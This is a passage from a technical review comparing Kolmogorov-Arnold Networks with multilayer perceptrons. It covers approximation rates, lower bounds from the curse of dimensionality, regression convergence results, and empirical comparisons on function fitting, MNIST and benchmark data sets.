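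h_3( h_1(x_1, x_2), h_2(x_3, x_4) )

With d inputs, such a tree contains d − 1 two-input functions. The matching network replaces each function with a small one-hidden-layer network that takes two inputs. If the functions have r derivatives, N units in each small network give an error of order N^(−r/2), whereas a single hidden layer that takes all d inputs gives N^(−r/d).

Errors made low in the tree pass through the functions above them. In the class that Mhaskar and colleagues studied, the two slopes of each function add up to at most 1, so these errors do not grow, and each level adds at most the error of one small network. A tree over 64 inputs has six levels, so its total error is at most six times that of one small network. If both slopes could be as large as 2, the bound would be 1,365 times that error.

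With 64 inputs, r = 4, an error of 0.01 for each small network and constants set to one, each of the 63 networks needs 10 units, for a total of 630. A single hidden layer that relies only on the smoothness of the whole function needs 10^32 units.

Poggio and colleagues extended the result from trees to other ways of nesting functions. If the v-th function in the nest has d_v inputs and m_v derivatives, the network needs a number of units of order

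Σ_v ε^(−d_v/m_v)

Their example is |x² − y²|. Approximating it to within an error of ε takes on the order of ε^(−2) parameters if we use only the fact that it has two inputs and bounded slope, or 10,000 for an error of 0.01. Treating it as a polynomial followed by an absolute value reduces this to the order of ε^(−1), or 100 for the same error.

A target with a smooth KAN representation also belongs to this family, since it is built from one-variable functions and sums. A one-variable function with four derivatives takes ε^(−1/4) units, which gives the same exponent of 4 that Liu and colleagues obtained with cubic splines. So an MLP has the same favourable rate on these targets if its connections include those of the target, as they do in any large enough fully connected network. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find the right weights.

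### A lower bound on Sobolev balls

Ni, Guo and colleagues (October 2026) proved in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* that KANs cannot avoid the curse of dimensionality on targets without such a structure. The targets are all functions on the unit cube whose values and partial derivatives up to order r stay between −1 and 1. Suppose a spline KAN of some fixed shape, with P coefficients, can approximate every one of these functions within ε.

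1. Divide the cube into M^d small cubes, and place in each one a smooth bump that is zero outside it. Give each bump a height of either 3ε or 0. Narrow bumps have large derivatives, so the limit on the derivatives restricts M to about ε^(−1/r), up to a constant. All 2^(M^d) combinations of heights belong to the class.
2. A network within ε of such a function has a value of at least 2ε at the centre of a high bump and at most ε where the height is 0. Checking whether the output exceeds 1.5ε therefore recovers all the heights. By changing its coefficients, the KAN can produce every possible yes-or-no labelling of M^d points.
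3. The KAN converts exactly into an MLP with the activation max(0, z)^k. The number of units is proportional to P, so connecting every unit to every other takes at most a constant times P² parameters.
4. An MLP of this kind with W parameters can produce every labelling of at most a constant times W² points. Its output is piecewise polynomial in the parameters, and that limits how many patterns of signs it can have.

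Together, these steps show that M^d is at most a constant times P^4. Substituting the value of M gives

P ≥ c·ε^(−d/(4r))

The fourth step is necessary because a few real parameters can encode any amount of information. For example, the three-parameter cosine formula can label any number of points, whereas piecewise polynomials cannot.

With 100 inputs and two derivatives, the exponent is 12.5, so halving the error multiplies the lower bound on the number of parameters by about 5,800. With 50 derivatives, it multiplies the bound by only 1.4. The number of parameters actually needed may grow faster than this bound. Ni and colleagues recount that an earlier construction by Wang and colleagues reaches an error of order P^(−2r/d). At that rate, with two derivatives, halving the error takes 34 million times as many parameters. The growth rate for the best possible KANs lies somewhere between the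 lower bound and this construction. If the depth grows no faster than a power of log(1/ε), the exponent in the lower bound doubles, apart from logarithms, so the factor of 34 million applies to the lower bound as well.

For a fixed error, the bound grows exponentially with the number of inputs, d, only if the error is below a low threshold that does not depend on d. With r = 2, the proof uses a bump of height 1 and width 1, whose second derivative must reach at least 16 somewhere, so the threshold is below 0.00033 for functions with values up to 1. At a sixteenth of the threshold, the bound is proportional to 2^(d/2), which is about 1,000 for 20 inputs and 10^15 for 100. The theorem therefore does not rule out that a small KAN can approximate all these functions to within 1 percent.

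The theorem allows any depth and different knots on every edge, so it still applies when the grids move during training. It does not cover multiplication nodes, edge functions built from sinusoids, wavelets or ratios of polynomials, or the SiLU branch in the edge functions that Liu and colleagues used. The result probably still holds with the SiLU branch, because networks of logistic units also have a capacity that is at most polynomial in the number of parameters.

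### Learning a KAN from noisy data

Similar rates hold for samples. Liu, Chatzi and Lai (2025), in *On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov–Arnold Network Regression Estimators*, studied KANs with one hidden layer of Q nodes, where Q is fixed:

f(x) = Σ_q g_q( Σ_j ψ_qj(x_j) )

If all the one-variable functions have r derivatives of bounded size, least squares with splines reaches a squared error of order

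(log n / n)^(2r/(2r+1))

for n samples. Without the logarithm, this is Stone's rate for additive models, and no method can beat that rate on this class. So the curves g_q outside the sums cost at most a logarithmic factor in the rate. The number of inputs still affects the constant. Kolmogorov's theorem does not extend the result to all continuous functions, because its outer functions are too rough to meet the assumption.

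The method needs limits on the size of the fitted functions. Some intervals of an outer function's grid may contain almost no data, and without limits the coefficients there can become huge without raising the training error. In the simulations, unrestricted coefficients would have reached 7,680 in one case, whereas the limits were all below 10.

Liu, Chatzi and Lai tested the rate on a sine of a sum of curves with r = 2. In theory, the error should fall at least about as fast as n^(−0.8) for this function. The table shows the measured exponents.

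| Inputs | KAN | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.88 | −0.54 |
| 10 | −0.95 | −0.21 |
| 20 | −1.08 | −0.04 |

Nearest-neighbour regression, which averages the outcomes of similar rows, hardly improves with more data when there are 20 inputs. Kernel regression, a smoother method, had an exponent as good as the KAN's with five inputs, but its exponent was only −0.18 with 20.

An MLP on the five-input target had an exponent of −0.95, no worse than the KAN's, but its error was typically 123 times as large. If that trend continued, the MLP would need about 160 times as many samples to match the KAN's error. This KAN had a single hidden node because the target has one, so it only had to estimate five inner curves and one outer curve, while the MLP had to learn that structure from the data. The factor of 123 therefore mostly measures the benefit of specifying the structure in advance.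 The factor was only 4.1 for a product of two curves and 1.4 for a single curve.

Accurate predictions do not guarantee that the curves are right. Doubling all the inner curves of a node and stretching its outer curve to match leaves every prediction unchanged, even if each curve must average to zero. Liu, Chatzi and Lai proved that the curves of a single node are unique up to shifts and this kind of rescaling if the outer curve is strictly increasing or decreasing and at least two inputs matter. They left the case of several nodes open. Two nodes whose outer curves are straight lines can divide the inner curves between them in any way without changing the predictions.

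Kratsios and Furuya (2025), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, proved approximation rates in Besov norms, which measure a function's size and smoothness. A small error in such a norm means the network also approximates the function's derivatives, up to some order, which is useful for differential equations. Unlike ordinary KANs, their networks have layers that first take linear combinations of their inputs, then apply a learnable curve to each node and add a shortcut around the curves.

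They also bound the number of noise-free samples for which the training error and the true error differ by at most ε. For targets of smoothness α, it is of order

ε^(−2−d/α)

apart from logarithms. Kratsios and Furuya call this dimension-free, but the exponent contains d. With 100 inputs, halving ε takes 8 times as many samples if α = 100 and about 4.5 × 10^15 times as many if α = 2. The estimate avoids the curse only if the smoothness grows with the number of inputs.

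### What an MLP can represent and what training finds

Ni and colleagues returned to four of the five functions that Liu and colleagues had used to test the scaling. They left out xy because cubic splines represent it exactly on any grid, leaving no error to scale. For the other four, they built KANs directly from the known formulas, without training, and converted each into an MLP that computes the same function using the activation max(0, z)³. The slow progress of the MLPs in the original experiment therefore does not reflect a limit on what MLPs can represent, provided they have the right activation and enough units.

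The converted networks are much larger if we count every weight. For the 100-input target with eight intervals per spline, the KAN has 1,111 coefficients. The converted MLP, with 15 units per edge, has about 174,000 parameters, most of them zero. Its size grows like G² on fine grids because every unit in one hidden layer connects to every unit in the next. Its error therefore falls only like P^(−2).

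One more layer restores the exponent of 4. Six units can pass a sum along unchanged, because

(t + 1)³ − 2t³ + (t − 1)³ = 6t

and each cube takes two units. Placing these six units between the two large layers makes the number of parameters proportional to G again. On fine grids, the MLP then has about 100 times as many parameters as the KAN, so the KAN's advantage on this target is in the constant.

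Training is a separate obstacle. Ni and colleagues took a sum of 64 sine waves, each in one of 64 inputs, which an MLP with 64 sine units can represent exactly. With the correct weights set by hand, the MLP's squared error was 2 × 10^(−13). When it was trained from random weights, the error was 0.54, more than half of the target's variance. The MLP failed because training did not find the directions of the waves. When Ni and colleagues supplied only those directions and trained the rest, the error fell to 9 × 10^(−6).

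### When components mix inputs

To find which targets suit KANs and which suit MLPs, Ni and colleagues trained both on sums of ridge functions. They varied the number of inputs, the number of ridge functions and how many inputs each ridge function combines. For the ridge functions' curves, they used a parabola, a sine, SiLU and tanh. At each parameter budget from 250 to 100,000, they compared the best KAN with the best MLP from a search over sizes, learning rates and random starts. The MLP search also covered four activations.

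KANs had a large advantage when each ridge function used a single input. This target is an additive model of order 1, so a plain sum of splines would have been enough. When each component mixed several inputs, the advantage shrank sharply, and MLPs were usually better at the smallest budgets.

Part of the explanation is that a linear combination takes more parameters in a KAN than in an MLP. An MLP combines 16 inputs with 16 weights and a constant, while these KANs need at least 112 parameters, because every connection carries a spline with at least seven. With enough parameters, the flexible curves can help again. In the tests with parabolas and 16 inputs, KANs were ahead of MLPs at 100,000 parameters, however many inputs each component mixed.

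The result also depends on the MLP's activations. When the targets were sine waves and the MLPs had no sine units, KANs outperformed them in 20 of 24 settings with 4 or 16 inputs and 10,000 parameters. Even then, the KANs' advantage was much smaller when components mixed inputs. With 64 inputs and heavily mixed sine waves, neither network learned much.

### Digits with true and random labels

Ni and colleagues also compared the networks on MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They ran one test with correct labels and another in which each of the 60,000 training images had a random label from 0 to 9, so a network could exceed about 10 percent accuracy only by memorising. The table gives the percentage accuracy on new images for the correct labels and on the training images for the random labels.

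| Largest number of parameters | MLP, true labels | KAN, true labels | MLP, random labels | KAN, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 87.5 | 54.8 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| 20,000 | 94.9 | 89.6 | 18.2 | 13.4 |
| 100,000 | 98.0 | 96.0 | 47.6 | 16.9 |
| 500,000 | 98.6 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 19.4 |

The last row exaggerates the difference. Judging by the widths and depths that Ni and colleagues list, the largest KAN in the search had about 195,000 parameters, while the MLPs within the budget had up to about 400,000. At 100,000 parameters the sizes are closer, and the MLP still memorises far more labels. Memorising noise is not useful in itself, but the test shows how much of a network's capacity training can use. The KANs lacked the SiLU branch that Liu and colleagues added to make training easier, so standard KANs might do somewhat better.

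### Comparisons at equal budgets

A KAN needs more computation than an MLP with the same number of parameters, because evaluating a spline takes many more operations than multiplying by a weight. In *A preliminary study on continual learning in computer vision using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024), a KAN with about 815,000 parameters needed 52.9 million operations, while an MLP of about the same size needed 1.63 million.

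*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared KANs and MLPs with equal numbers of parameters, then with equal numbers of operations. On eight formulas from the KAN paper, KANs did better on seven when parameters were equal. When operations were equal, KANs did better on two, worse on one and about level on the other five. MLPs did better on six of eight tabular data sets, all eight image data sets and both audio data sets. They also did better on one of the two text data sets, while the result on the other depended on whether parameters or operations were equal.

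Yu and colleagues then gave the MLPs B-spline activations. The modified MLPs matched or beat KANs on all eight formulas but improved little on images. KANs' advantage on formulas therefore seems to come from the learnable curves rather than from having a separate curve on every connection. It may also reflect the choice of tasks, since the formulas come from the set of special functions on which Liu and colleagues had already found KANs more accurate than MLPs.

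The same study tested forgetting by training on three groups of MNIST digits in turn. Afterwards, the KANs misclassified every digit from the first two groups. An MLP with about 400,000 parameters still got 74 and 65 percent right.

KANs have had the most support on differential equations, but the evidence is mixed. According to Ni and colleagues, Shukla and colleagues found in 2024 that spline KANs were less accurate and less efficient than comparable MLPs on the equations they tested. KANs with polynomial edge functions were sensitive to random initialisation and to the degree of the polynomials. More recent work is more favourable. Wang, a co-author of the original KAN paper, maintains that KANs scale faster than MLPs both on differential equations and in fitting functions. *SW-KAN* (2026) cites a study of the equations for stress and deformation in solids, in which KANs trained to satisfy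 the equations were more accurate than MLPs and converged faster. Solutions of differential equations often have only two or three inputs and no measurement noise, which suits splines but does not test how KANs perform in high dimensions.

For ordinary classification, the computation KANs require remains a drawback. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) compared KANs with MLPs on 12 data sets. The KANs had about 16 times as many parameters and took more than 30 seconds to train on every data set, while the MLPs rarely took more than five. Predictions often took over 100 milliseconds with a KAN and about 3 with an MLP. Part of this gap comes from the KANs' larger size, so it would probably be smaller between networks of equal size.
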